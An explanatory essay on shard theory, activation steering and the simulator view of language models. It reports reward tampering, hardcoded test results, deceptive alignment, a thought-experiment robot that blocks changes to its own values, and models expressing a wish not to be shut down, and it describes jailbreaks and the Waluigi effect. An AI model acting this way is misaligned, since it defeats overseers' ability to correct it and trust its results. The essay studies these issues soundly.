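What an agent comes to value depends heavily on whether it finds the reward button too early. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), an essay on the psychology of learning, describes rats that could press a lever to stimulate their own reward system. They pressed it to exhaustion and ignored food even when they were starving. This fits Turner's account, since each burst of reward strengthened the pressing, but the same behavior in a robot would still be a problem for its owner. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do.

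Some algorithms also aim at reward more directly. The forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that a broad range of algorithms do this. Turner had restricted his main claim to algorithms that do not plan with an explicit model of the world. He accepted that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over all computable worlds, would seize control of its reward. But people plan, and capable AI systems will too. A commenter on *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* expected systems good at predicting reward to work out what it is and start pursuing it.

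Turner had argued that an agent early in its training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. This argument also failed to account for language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 he withdrew it and said he now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it.

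Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function. It did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models at the time often took unintended shortcuts, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model exploits a badly specified task and need not value the reward itself. The distinction is sound but hard to test because, as he admits, different motives can produce the same behaviour.

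An agent that understands its own training can also be dangerous even if it doesn't want reward. Pope said it would probably want control of the button, if only to stop people from changing its values. For the same reason, it might behave well in training and differently afterwards, which alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. A critic in the discussion of *Contra Shard Theory, in the Context of the Diamond Maximizer* thought Turner had dismissed this problem too easily.

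### What this would change in alignment

Many alignment researchers had looked for an objective that would be safe for a powerful AI to maximise. If reward shapes an agent without specifying its goals, nobody needs to find such an objective, just as parents can praise a child for sharing without defining generosity. Turner proposed that engineers think of reward as a schedule for strengthening the right computations at the right time.

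Human development is then evidence about how to do this. Pope compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours almost exactly but misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. A second painter matches the colours less well but gets some of the texture and smell right without trying to. Pope argued that we understand human values too poorly to list what a copy must include, so it is safer to imitate the process that produced them. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a good camera is much easier to obtain than a good painter. Pope replied that alignment has no equivalent of the camera, because only deep learning has produced capable systems.

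The third change concerns how good an AI's values need to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued that human value is fragile, so that an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might create a worthless future. David Udell's overview, also called *Shard Theory*, argues instead that success in alignment comes in degrees. An AI with many shards, only some of them good, might still preserve an enormous amount of what people care about. This depends on the good shards keeping their influence as the AI becomes more capable.

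### Training an AI to care about diamonds

In October 2022 Turner described how simple methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values, which leaves only the question of whether training can make an AI care about a chosen thing. For the purposes of the exercise, it is fine if the AI kills everyone, and in his story it does. The training has four stages:

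1. A network learns to predict sensory data and to imitate people carrying out physical tasks. Turner expects it to acquire a concept of a diamond on the way, an assumption he bases on the natural abstraction hypothesis.
2. Trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to use the concept of a diamond, so training should strengthen decisions based on it.
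3. The robot solves mazes, plays chess and moves on to harder tasks, with a diamond at the end of each. Trainers also reward it for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds and penalise it for choosing two for certain, so that it learns to prefer the higher average.
4. The robot comes to understand its own training. It sees that further changes could make it care less about diamonds, and it prevents them. Its shards then settle their conflicts in what Turner calls a "values handshake", which produces one consistent set of goals.

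The robot would also acquire shards for power and games, and weaker ones for human approval and reward. Turner expected the diamond shard to become the strongest because a diamond was present every time the robot earned a reward.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who also criticized natural abstractions, doubted nearly every stage. He argued that training a robot only to approach diamonds would not teach it to think, and that harder tasks would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world. He added that the robot would probably also come to value substitutes for diamonds, such as glitter or stones cut in a certain style.

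His most serious objection was that nobody can predict what a mixture of shards will become once the agent reflects on it. People care about others too much to kill 100,000 of them face to face, but some could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about everyone. People also don't always follow their strongest feeling when they reflect. A person who loves mocking a rival group, and feels only slightly uneasy about it, may still decide to stop.

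Turner replied that the substitutes would probably exist alongside a diamond shard and need not replace it. He also argued that an agent whose decisions depended mainly on diamonds would never adopt new goals that led to fewer of them. He thought the mocking would lose because it conflicts directly with other strong shards that are active during reflection. A shard for making staples, by contrast, would compete with the diamond shard only for materials, so the two could trade.

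This works only if diamonds still dominate the robot's values when it begins to reflect. One commenter plausibly argued that the shards that survive might instead be those most involved in reflection, such as shards for doing science or gaining power. The rest might end up like an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which people plan around without thinking that eating ice cream is morally important. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more situation to train, and rewarding the AI when its reflections favour diamonds. *Shard Theory Alignment Requires Magic* argues that the right shards must form before the AI can lock in its values, and that even if some schedule would achieve this, researchers might not discover it soon enough.

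Evolution gave people drives that usually led to offspring, such as desire for sex and concern for the young. One commenter in the discussion doubted that greater intelligence would ever make people stop having children, but another replied that people have fewer children as education and income rise. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, some people keep pets instead of having babies, and a birth rate that stays below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. Udell's hope faces the same risk, because partly right values can work for a very long time and then fail when new options appear.

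Soares added that MIRI had posed the diamond problem to learn how to aim a mind at a target reliably, and that no one would learn this from a recipe that might yield some diamonds. Turner thought an agent that maximises one quantity was an unnatural thing to aim for. He compared his proposal to advising someone to solve a vision task with deep learning, which is useful advice even though it does not explain how the network will recognise anything.

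### Genes and the blank slate

Pope and Turner assume that most circuits in the brain start out largely random and get their content from learning. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called this a relatively "blank slate" theory and argued that research on heritability contradicts it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, which found that heritability averaged 49 per cent and that growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. He put the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. He also thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall after birth, whereas for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood.

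These figures are compatible with shard theory. Suppose children have otherwise identical experiences but differ in how rewarding they find a smile. Those who find smiles most rewarding will form the strongest friendship shards. Differences in how much the children value friends will then be 100 per cent heritable, even though every child learned to value them. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain was a major source for shard theory, similarly explained the rise in heritability with age by arguing that people need time to find the company and ideas that suit their inborn rewards. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical value. He thought the theory excluded only extreme genetic determinism, which also means that heritability gives it little support.

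Miller and Turner still disagreed about what genes can specify. Turner argued that the genome cannot contain a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death, because nothing fixes in advance where in the brain that concept will form. Miller answered that genes build hands even though nobody can trace how. The comparison is imperfect because a hand does not have to connect to a concept that its owner will learn years later. But Turner accepts that evolution can shape values by less direct routes, for example by making people care more about their own group. If there are many such routes, human development is a weaker guide to AI, because engineers would have to discover and copy those routes.

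### Plans, stories and other people

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* accepts that shards resemble conditioning, in which rewards and punishments shape behaviour, but points out that people learn in many other ways. Someone reaching for a colleague's juice may stop when they remember whose it is. People also imitate each other from infancy, and they probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others have told or shown them. For example, a woman might stand by someone because her grandmother told her stories about loyalty.

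A shard theorist could reply that Mia learned to predict how loyal people behave and was then rewarded with approval for behaving that way. That is plausible, but much of the explanation then rests on prediction and culture, which shard theory covers in less detail than reward.

The essay works through nine theses that Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the 2023 review of natural abstractions, wrote to summarize shard theory. One is that shards capable of planning will gain power over the others, as when a shard for staying healthy steers someone away from a sweet shop. But if that happened reliably, people wouldn't struggle to stick to diets. Another is that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and relatively little on its design. But a dog raised exactly like a child would grow up with very different values. This difference is a serious problem for applying lessons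 from people to AI, because a language model differs from a person in more ways than a dog does.

### What counts as a shard?

Pope and Turner define a shard so broadly that almost any habit would count as one. One reader asked whether a shard is a group of neurons, how many it contains, and whether neurons can move between shards during training. The definition doesn't answer these questions, and later attempts to make it more exact bear on whether the theory can be proved wrong. A defender insisted that "a shard made me do it" can't explain just any behaviour. That is true if we know which rewards an agent received and when, but we rarely know this about people. Udell's *Shard Theory* admits that the theory fails to account for some known facts about people, which might well falsify it.

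Another reader complained that Pope and Turner had neglected the most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past introductory material. He had also come to see further theory as less important while some of his basic suspicions about real systems remained unconfirmed.

Artificial networks are easier to test than people because researchers can record every reward a network receives. The theory's supporters expected a trained network to have several goals, each active in different situations. They thought researchers could use the network's past rewards to predict which goal would be active, and could alter the parts of each goal separately.

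## What did experiments growing out of shard theory find?

Alex Turner and a small team from the SERI MATS programme tested these expectations in early 2023 on a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the network earns a reward of 10 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After 200 million moves, the mouse nearly always reached the cheese. When Langosco's group put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the top right anyway.

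To a shard theorist, reward had strengthened two habits, heading for cheese and heading for the corner, because in training they nearly always coincided. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, separated them by collecting 5,239 new mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the two at a fork. It got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could partly predict the outcome from three distances:

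- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.

A statistical model using these distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

### Which predictions held?

The team wrote down predictions as they worked. Before publishing any results, they also invited outsiders to make predictions, in Turner's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). The readers who answered disagreed widely. Four of them estimated the probability that the network would turn out to plan for a single objective, giving 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 per cent.

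The team had expected the mouse to have at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, with the situation determining which it pursued. This was roughly right, but in some mazes the mouse went to neither place. The team admitted in its first forum post on the results, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), that it had wrongly dismissed such cases as exceptions.

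The team's most distinctive prediction was that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behavior even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that simply wants cheese soon should respond only to the number of steps, since it cannot walk through walls. A habit formed by reward might respond to both, because during training the cheese was near in both senses whenever the mouse was about to reach it. The team's first analysis supported this prediction.

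Further analysis cast doubt on the effect. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner found that leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese lowered the accuracy of their predictions only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. Turner regretted making the effect a headline result. The October paper still presents it as evidence that seeing nearby cheese activates the goal, but I would not put much weight on it.

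The cheese's distance from the corner had a much stronger effect. When this distance was left out, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. This fits the idea that a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward formed it.

The team expected the mouse to be less likely to go for the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, but their first analysis showed the opposite. Distances in a maze are closely correlated, which can make such an analysis misleading, and later work treated the result as a statistical artefact.

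### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through its calculation, the network holds 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. The team looked through the rest and found eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

To check that the network used these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze with the channels' values replaced by those from another. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in different places. The channels therefore carry mostly information about the cheese's location, but also some other information.

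The team then set one activation out of 32,768 to 5.5, in channel 55 at a spot where there was no cheese, and the mouse often went there. Five readers had estimated the chance that editing at most 0.01 per cent of the activations would send the mouse to a range of places in most mazes, giving answers from 1 to 40 per cent. This partly came true, as the edit worked well towards the top right and less well elsewhere.

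Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the mouse to a chosen square by the average probability per step that it followed the shortest path there. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Even at the higher figure, the chance of taking ten steps in a row without a wrong or idle move is under 3 per cent, although a mouse that hesitates can still reach the square. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team had not found.

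For an even simpler edit, the team ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If a network had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, this "cheese vector" would be (1, 1). They computed it once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it from the network's activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the vector did nothing. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

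The edits may have changed what the mouse wanted, or only what it could see. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position, which suggests that the vector hides cheese at a particular spot. A commenter on the first forum post likewise thought that channel 55 might encode a belief about where the cheese is, and no motivation. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that don't look like motivation, and that a signal guiding the mouse to cheese is one of them. His general point is fair, but an edit can change where the mouse goes without changing what it wants, and most of these edits seem to do that.

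### Shards or something simpler?

Grietzer and Turner thought that shards described the mouse better than a utility function did. Their main argument was that a simple agent with fixed values for cheese and corner, and a preference for getting things sooner, would care only about the number of steps. The straight-line effect, which is fragile, is the evidence against such an agent. They also offered a possible rival explanation, in which the mouse gains value from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount from sharing a square with the cheese, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would fit the data in detail but thought it was worth testing.

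One commenter suspected that the result came from a narrow training task. The commenter argued that if the cheese had appeared in 25 squares scattered over the maze, the network would have become a nearly perfect cheese-finder, and a simple goal would have predicted its behaviour best. Turner agreed that scattering the cheese would probably bring the network closer to that. But he pointed out that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block still sometimes ran to the top right. He added that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also mastered the training task, so a lack of capacity did not explain the behaviour.

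I think the mouse's behavior supports a modest version of shard theory. The mouse clearly has more than one tendency, and similarity to past rewards helps determine which one it follows. But most machine learning researchers would expect this of any network trained on two cues that always occur together, and Langosco's group had shown the basic effect before the team began. Only the test on straight-line distance could have distinguished shards from simpler explanations, and its result was weak.

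Later work on similar networks complicates the idea that each goal has its own part of the network. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network that collects a blue, a green and a red key in order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to every object, at different strengths. With no locks in the way, the network still went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. According to the summary, adding such a large amount may have worked through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

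If goals rely on the same parts of the network like this, removing one without disturbing the others will be harder than the cheese-channel results suggested. This overlap also leaves unclear what a shard would be inside a network. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), another study of a maze network, still calls the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question.

### How activation steering works

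The cheese vector led the team to guess that language models might be just as easy to edit. Early in the project, Turner put the chance of quickly changing a language model's values this way at 60 per cent. He lowered it to 35 per cent when some other vectors failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65 per cent after further results.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called their method activation addition. It has five steps:

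1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property you want to change, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations entering one layer, usually near the middle.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt. When it reaches the same layer, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations.
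5. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation as usual.

In symbols, the activations h become

h + c(h₊ − h₋),

where h₊ and h₋ come from the two prompts and c is the strength. The model's weights stay the same. Given the opening "I hate you because", a model steered with this vector continued with a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings, over 90 per cent of the texts written by GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, contained words about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent normally. The effect on toxic language was smaller. An automatic rating fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for one model, whose text also became less fluent, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for a newer one.

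A vector from a single pair of prompts is very noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in, so the prompts differed only in the final letter. One question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. They added the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt during generation.

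They tried this on seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to oneself. Llama 2 13B Chat normally gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. An instruction to be corrigible raised the probability to 0.79 without the vector and 0.93 with it. Steering alone beat an instruction alone on four of the seven behaviours. Steering failed on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, where adding the vector slightly lowered the score on the multiple-choice test. Very strong vectors also degraded the model's writing.

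### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering looked competitive with telling a model what to do in these early results, but not in a larger comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). *AxBench* tested whether two of Google's small Gemma models could be made to work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, on whether it followed the request and on how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any one of them gets zero overall.

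| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition to the weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Steering with a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Steering with a difference of averages is essentially Panickssery's method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Prompting scored even higher on the larger Gemma model, at about 1.07, while the score for steering with a difference of averages hardly changed.

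The same difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction in the activations can therefore reveal what a model is processing without being a good way to control it. *AxBench* measures whether a model brings up a topic, which is easy to achieve by prompting, so its results are weaker evidence about traits such as honesty.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced a better way to train steering, which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept in a model's answers, the method also withstood jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's instructions) that made prompting fail. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that a better way of choosing and labelling features brought sparse autoencoders close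 to LoRA on *AxBench*. That is a big improvement, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

AI companies took up the method early as a research tool. Three of the six researchers behind contrastive activation addition worked at Anthropic. The company later released "Golden Gate Claude", a public demonstration in which altered activations made its model constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Using steering to improve a product has been harder. A team at Google DeepMind trained steering vectors to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. The vectors at first beat prompts containing worked examples. After a model update, a prompt with 256 examples gave 95 per cent accuracy on the main test, compared with 92.6 per cent for steering, so the team ended the project.

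The case for steering is strongest when a model cannot be trusted to follow a prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that telling a deceptive model to be honest may achieve nothing, whereas steering acts on its activations directly. It also notes that the usual methods need many examples of both good and bad behaviour, and a model that rarely misbehaves may not supply any bad ones. A vector trained on a single example would avoid this problem if it also worked in other situations.

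### Does the tool support the theory?

Turner later claimed credit for foreseeing how important activation steering would become, and he deserves some of it. But the method does not depend on shard theory. Before the maze study, researchers had already added vectors to make faces in generated images smile, in 2016, and extracted steering vectors from a language model, in 2022. Work on finding a direction for truth in a model's activations inspired Turner's cheese vector.

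Steering works if a network represents a property, such as cheese, weddings or honesty, as a direction that its later layers use. A network with one fixed goal could do this just as well as a network with many shards, so successful steering does not show that a network has shards. For the same reason, it is not evidence against shard theory when a prompt changes a model's behavior more effectively than a steering vector.

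*Interim research report* is more relevant because it examines what training does to a model. It fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B to prefer either risky or safe options. A typical question offered a choice between a meme that would certainly get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. Training mostly had the same effect as adding a steering vector, which supports the idea that training strengthens particular influences on decisions. However, a shard is supposed to become active only in certain contexts, while a vector added everywhere pushes constantly in one direction. To tell whether training produces a shard or a constant push, researchers would have to measure the effect in situations unlike the training questions.

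### What about reward?

Turner had also claimed that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. The mouse's behavior is consistent with this claim, since only cheese ever earned the network a reward, yet the mouse missed it in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork. But the network saw only a picture of the maze and had no memory, so it had no way to learn about reward as something separate from cheese and could hardly have come to want it. The study shows that when two things always occur together in training, reward does not determine which one an agent will pursue, but it cannot show what an agent would do if it understood how people were scoring it.

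The team's questionnaire also included a more direct test. Besides choosing moves, the maze network estimates how much reward it will receive from each position, because the training algorithm needs this estimate. The team asked respondents to predict how often the network's most likely move would lead to the position with the highest estimate. Frequent disagreement would mean that the network contained information about future reward that did not control its choices. Predictions varied here too, and the first forum post listed this comparison among the results still to come.

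Language models are trained on text about reward and grading, so researchers can test them more directly. Suppose a model was rewarded in training for writing programs that pass certain checks, and it learned to write the expected results straight into its programs. Reward may have strengthened a habit, as Turner would expect, or the model may be pursuing a high score. Researchers could truthfully tell the model that the grader now penalises this trick. A model with only the habit should tend to continue, while one pursuing a high score should stop and look for another way to get it. A model that aims to do what its users ask should also stop, so a further test would need a grader that rewards something the users clearly don't want.

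By this standard, the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function gives mixed evidence. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of trials, which favours Turner because the behaviour was far from the normal result of training. But rewriting the function is more than repeating a trick the model already knew, so training on lesser forms of cheating can occasionally lead a model to interfere with the reward itself.

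## Is a language model an agent or a simulator of agents?

Asking whether a language model is pursuing a high score or repeating a habit assumes that the model itself has motives. In September 2022, janus argued that a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, is usually the wrong place to look for motives. Such a model can write both sides of a quarrel between a miser and a saint, who want different things, without wanting either thing itself.

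### Agents, genies and oracles

Nick Bostrom and other early writers on AI risk sorted the AIs they expected into types. An agent pursues a goal, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions as truthfully as it can. GPT-3 fit none of these descriptions. A base model given the question "How do we solve world hunger?" might add twenty more hard questions, since such questions often come in lists. One user got the right answer out of GPT-3 only by telling it to write as a much smarter version of itself, whereas an oracle would have given its best answer without that instruction.

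janus objected to describing GPT-3 as an agent whose goal is to predict text. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off, but janus argued that nothing in training would teach a base model to do either. Developers train the network on real text, and its loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The network's own guesses never become part of the text, so it cannot lower its loss by steering towards easy passages. If a phrase continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent, the average loss is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. An agent rewarded for each correct guess would always guess "tea".

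### A physics engine for text

Writing text, unlike training, feeds the network's output back into it. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, separates the process into a probability distribution P and a rule for sampling from it:

wₙ₊₁ = Sample(P(· | w₁, …, wₙ), r).

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words so far and r is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example above, the rule could pick "tea" whenever r is below 0.7.

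A language model generates text much as a physics engine simulates motion in a video game. The engine takes the position and speed of every object, applies a rule to get the next moment, and repeats. In text generation, the text so far is the state, the network is the rule, and each new word is a step in time. janus called the network a simulator and anything that takes shape in the text a simulacrum. A simulacrum can have goals, like a detective solving a case, or have none, like a storm. Several can share a scene, and any of them can vanish when the scene changes.

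janus thought people were wrong to conclude that GPT-3 could not do something because it had failed under one prompt. They had tested one simulacrum, and another prompt might produce a better one. In janus's view, attributing the simulacrum's failure to GPT-3 was like attributing a student's failed exam to the laws of physics because the student obeys them.

The analogy has a weakness, which janus acknowledged. A physics engine has the complete state of its world, but a page of text leaves out nearly everything about the situation that produced it, so the network has to infer who is probably writing and why.

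### One prompt, two writers

An ideal predictor would handle this uncertainty by averaging over the possible writers:

P(next word | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) × P(next word | text, k),

where k runs over every kind of person or process that could have produced the text. Each new word w then changes the probabilities of the writers by Bayes' rule:

P(k | text, w) ∝ P(k | text) × P(w | text, k).

Suppose the prompt is a letter to a newspaper: "Dear Margaret, my sourdough won't rise. What should I do?" The reply is equally likely to come from a real cookery columnist or a humorist parodying one. The columnist would begin with "First, check your starter" 10 per cent of the time, and the humorist 2 per cent. The columnist would begin with "Apologise to it" 0.01 per cent of the time, and the humorist 1 per cent.

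If the reply opens with the starter, the probability of the columnist rises to 83 per cent, and Margaret will probably go on to discuss flour and room temperature. If it opens with the apology, the probability of the humorist rises to 99 per cent, and she may well recommend flowers. The network is the same in both cases, but the opening is drawn at random, so chance in the first few words can determine whether the columnist or the humorist writes the rest.

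Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, gave an OpenAI model the start of a news report, datelined New York, in which the politician John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he estimated that the model assigned about a 90 per cent probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model had no way to determine which of the paper's writers was responsible, or the date. Greenblatt therefore disliked the phrase "a simulation", because it suggests one definite world with one definite author. janus had always meant a spread of possibilities, so their disagreement here is mostly about the word.

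The formula describes good predictions, but a network could approximate them without storing a list of writers. As with Alice and Bob's bent coin, two different lists of writers can imply the same probabilities for every word.

### What would follow for safety

The older theory of AI risk was that a capable AI would have a goal and seek power to achieve it. janus proposed instead that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. As the model improves, it also gets better at predicting what unskilled agents would do. Its capability could therefore grow without the network having a goal of its own, and a base model would have no reason to stop a simulated character's scene from ending.

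The simulated characters could still be dangerous, because a persuasive or scheming simulacrum can affect the world if someone acts on what it writes. For example, a user might ask for the best way to obtain paperclips, and the network might continue the text with a program that would pursue paperclips without limit. The network would only be continuing a document, but a careless user might run the program.

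Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in January 2023. He compared the characters to masks, and suggested that further training changes which mask a model wears but not what kind of thing the model is. On this view, a model says it is a language model because trainers rewarded it for saying so, and it would say it was Darth Vader if they had rewarded that instead. ChatGPT's assistant is therefore one more character. Alexander was unsure whether the theory gave alignment researchers anything they could not get by thinking about agents directly, since a simulated agent can have bad goals for all the usual reasons.

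### The Waluigi effect

If training selects a character, it might also make unwanted ones easier to elicit. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, Nardo (2023) argued that after a model is trained to show a good trait, users can more easily get it to show the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful double of Nintendo's Luigi. The name was already in use on Twitter in February 2023, according to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, and Nardo's post followed in March.

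Nardo gives the example of a chatbot whose prompt has it forcefully declare that croissants are terrible. A reader who found this dialogue at the start of a novel might guess that the speaker lives under a tyranny that forbids croissants and will be leading an uprising by the end. A model trained on novels may predict the same plot. Ordinary text supports a similar inference, since a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with such discussion.

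Nardo also argued from description length. It takes a lot of information to specify a character who is polite, honest and loyal in just the way a company wants. Once a prompt or a training run has specified that character, specifying its opposite takes very little more. For example, if the good character takes 200 bits, its opposite might take 201 from scratch, but only one more once the good character has been specified.

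A stronger claim was that the model can switch from the good character to the bad one but not back. A rude character can pretend to be polite, so a polite reply does not rule it out, whereas a rude reply does rule out a polite character. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation would always end with the model playing the bad character.

A commenter showed that this does not follow, because Nardo had left out that good behaviour is evidence of a good character. Suppose the good character always says A, the bad one says A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. The chance that a B ever appears is then at most one half, however long the conversation. Each A halves the odds that the character is bad, so after ten in a row the probability that it is bad is 1/1,025.

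Another commenter partly defended the claim by giving the predictor a short memory. If it uses only the last ten letters, the probability of the bad character never falls below 1/1,025, so the chance of a B at the next step never falls below 1/2,050, and a B will eventually appear. If none appears in the first ten letters, the average wait is about another 2,050 steps. If the bad character says only B after its first B, the predictor never returns to the good character. Nardo accepted the correction and agreed that the change was not inevitable, since a text can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. In this example, the effect weakens very quickly as the memory gets longer. A longer memory would not help against a bad character that behaved exactly like the good one until some trigger, because good behaviour would then be no evidence either way.

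The evidence for the theory was thin. Nardo pointed to published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again, but people share the conversations that go wrong, so these cannot show how often a chatbot recovers. One reader got ChatGPT to give a forbidden answer, but it behaved well again at the next request. Nardo also cited users who got ChatGPT to break its rules by having it play a rebel, and experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human ratings more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Neither isolates the effect. A more capable model is better at following strange prompts of all kinds, including ones that ask for a villain. A fairer test would compare how easily the same prompts bring out the opposite of some trait in a base model and in a copy trained towards that trait.

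The argument also applies better to some traits than others. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that training for a simple trait should not make its opposite easier to reach if both are already common in the data. For example, training a model to be polite should not make rudeness easier to reach, because the data already contains plenty of rude people.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later gave the effect a mathematical form. They treat each subagent i inside a network as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes o, and combine them by multiplication:

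P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …,

where the weights β add up to one and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This differs from averaging over possible writers. If two equally weighted subagents give a word probabilities of 0.64 and 0.01, the average is 0.325, but the product rule gives 0.08 before the division by Z, so one subagent can nearly veto what another favours. The rule follows from their choice to treat the logarithm of a probability as a subagent's utility, which they base on the fact that training pushes a network to give real text a high log-probability. Adding up the subagents' utilities then amounts to multiplying their probabilities.

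In this model, drawing out a benevolent character does induce an antagonistic one. They also prove that, for small changes, deliberately drawing out the antagonistic character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent one. This result is useful for training and much clearer than Nardo's claim. Experiments would have to establish whether characters in a real language model combine in this way.

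### Does "simulator" say more than "predictor"?

Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubted that the theory added much to the plain statement that a model predicts which word would come next in its training data. She thought the plain statement also prevented mistakes, such as some people's belief that a perfect language model could reveal a computer's passwords if prompted to imitate that computer's terminal, or report the result of an experiment too expensive to run. The model predicts documents, and if nobody has run the experiment, the most likely document containing a result is one in which somebody made it up.

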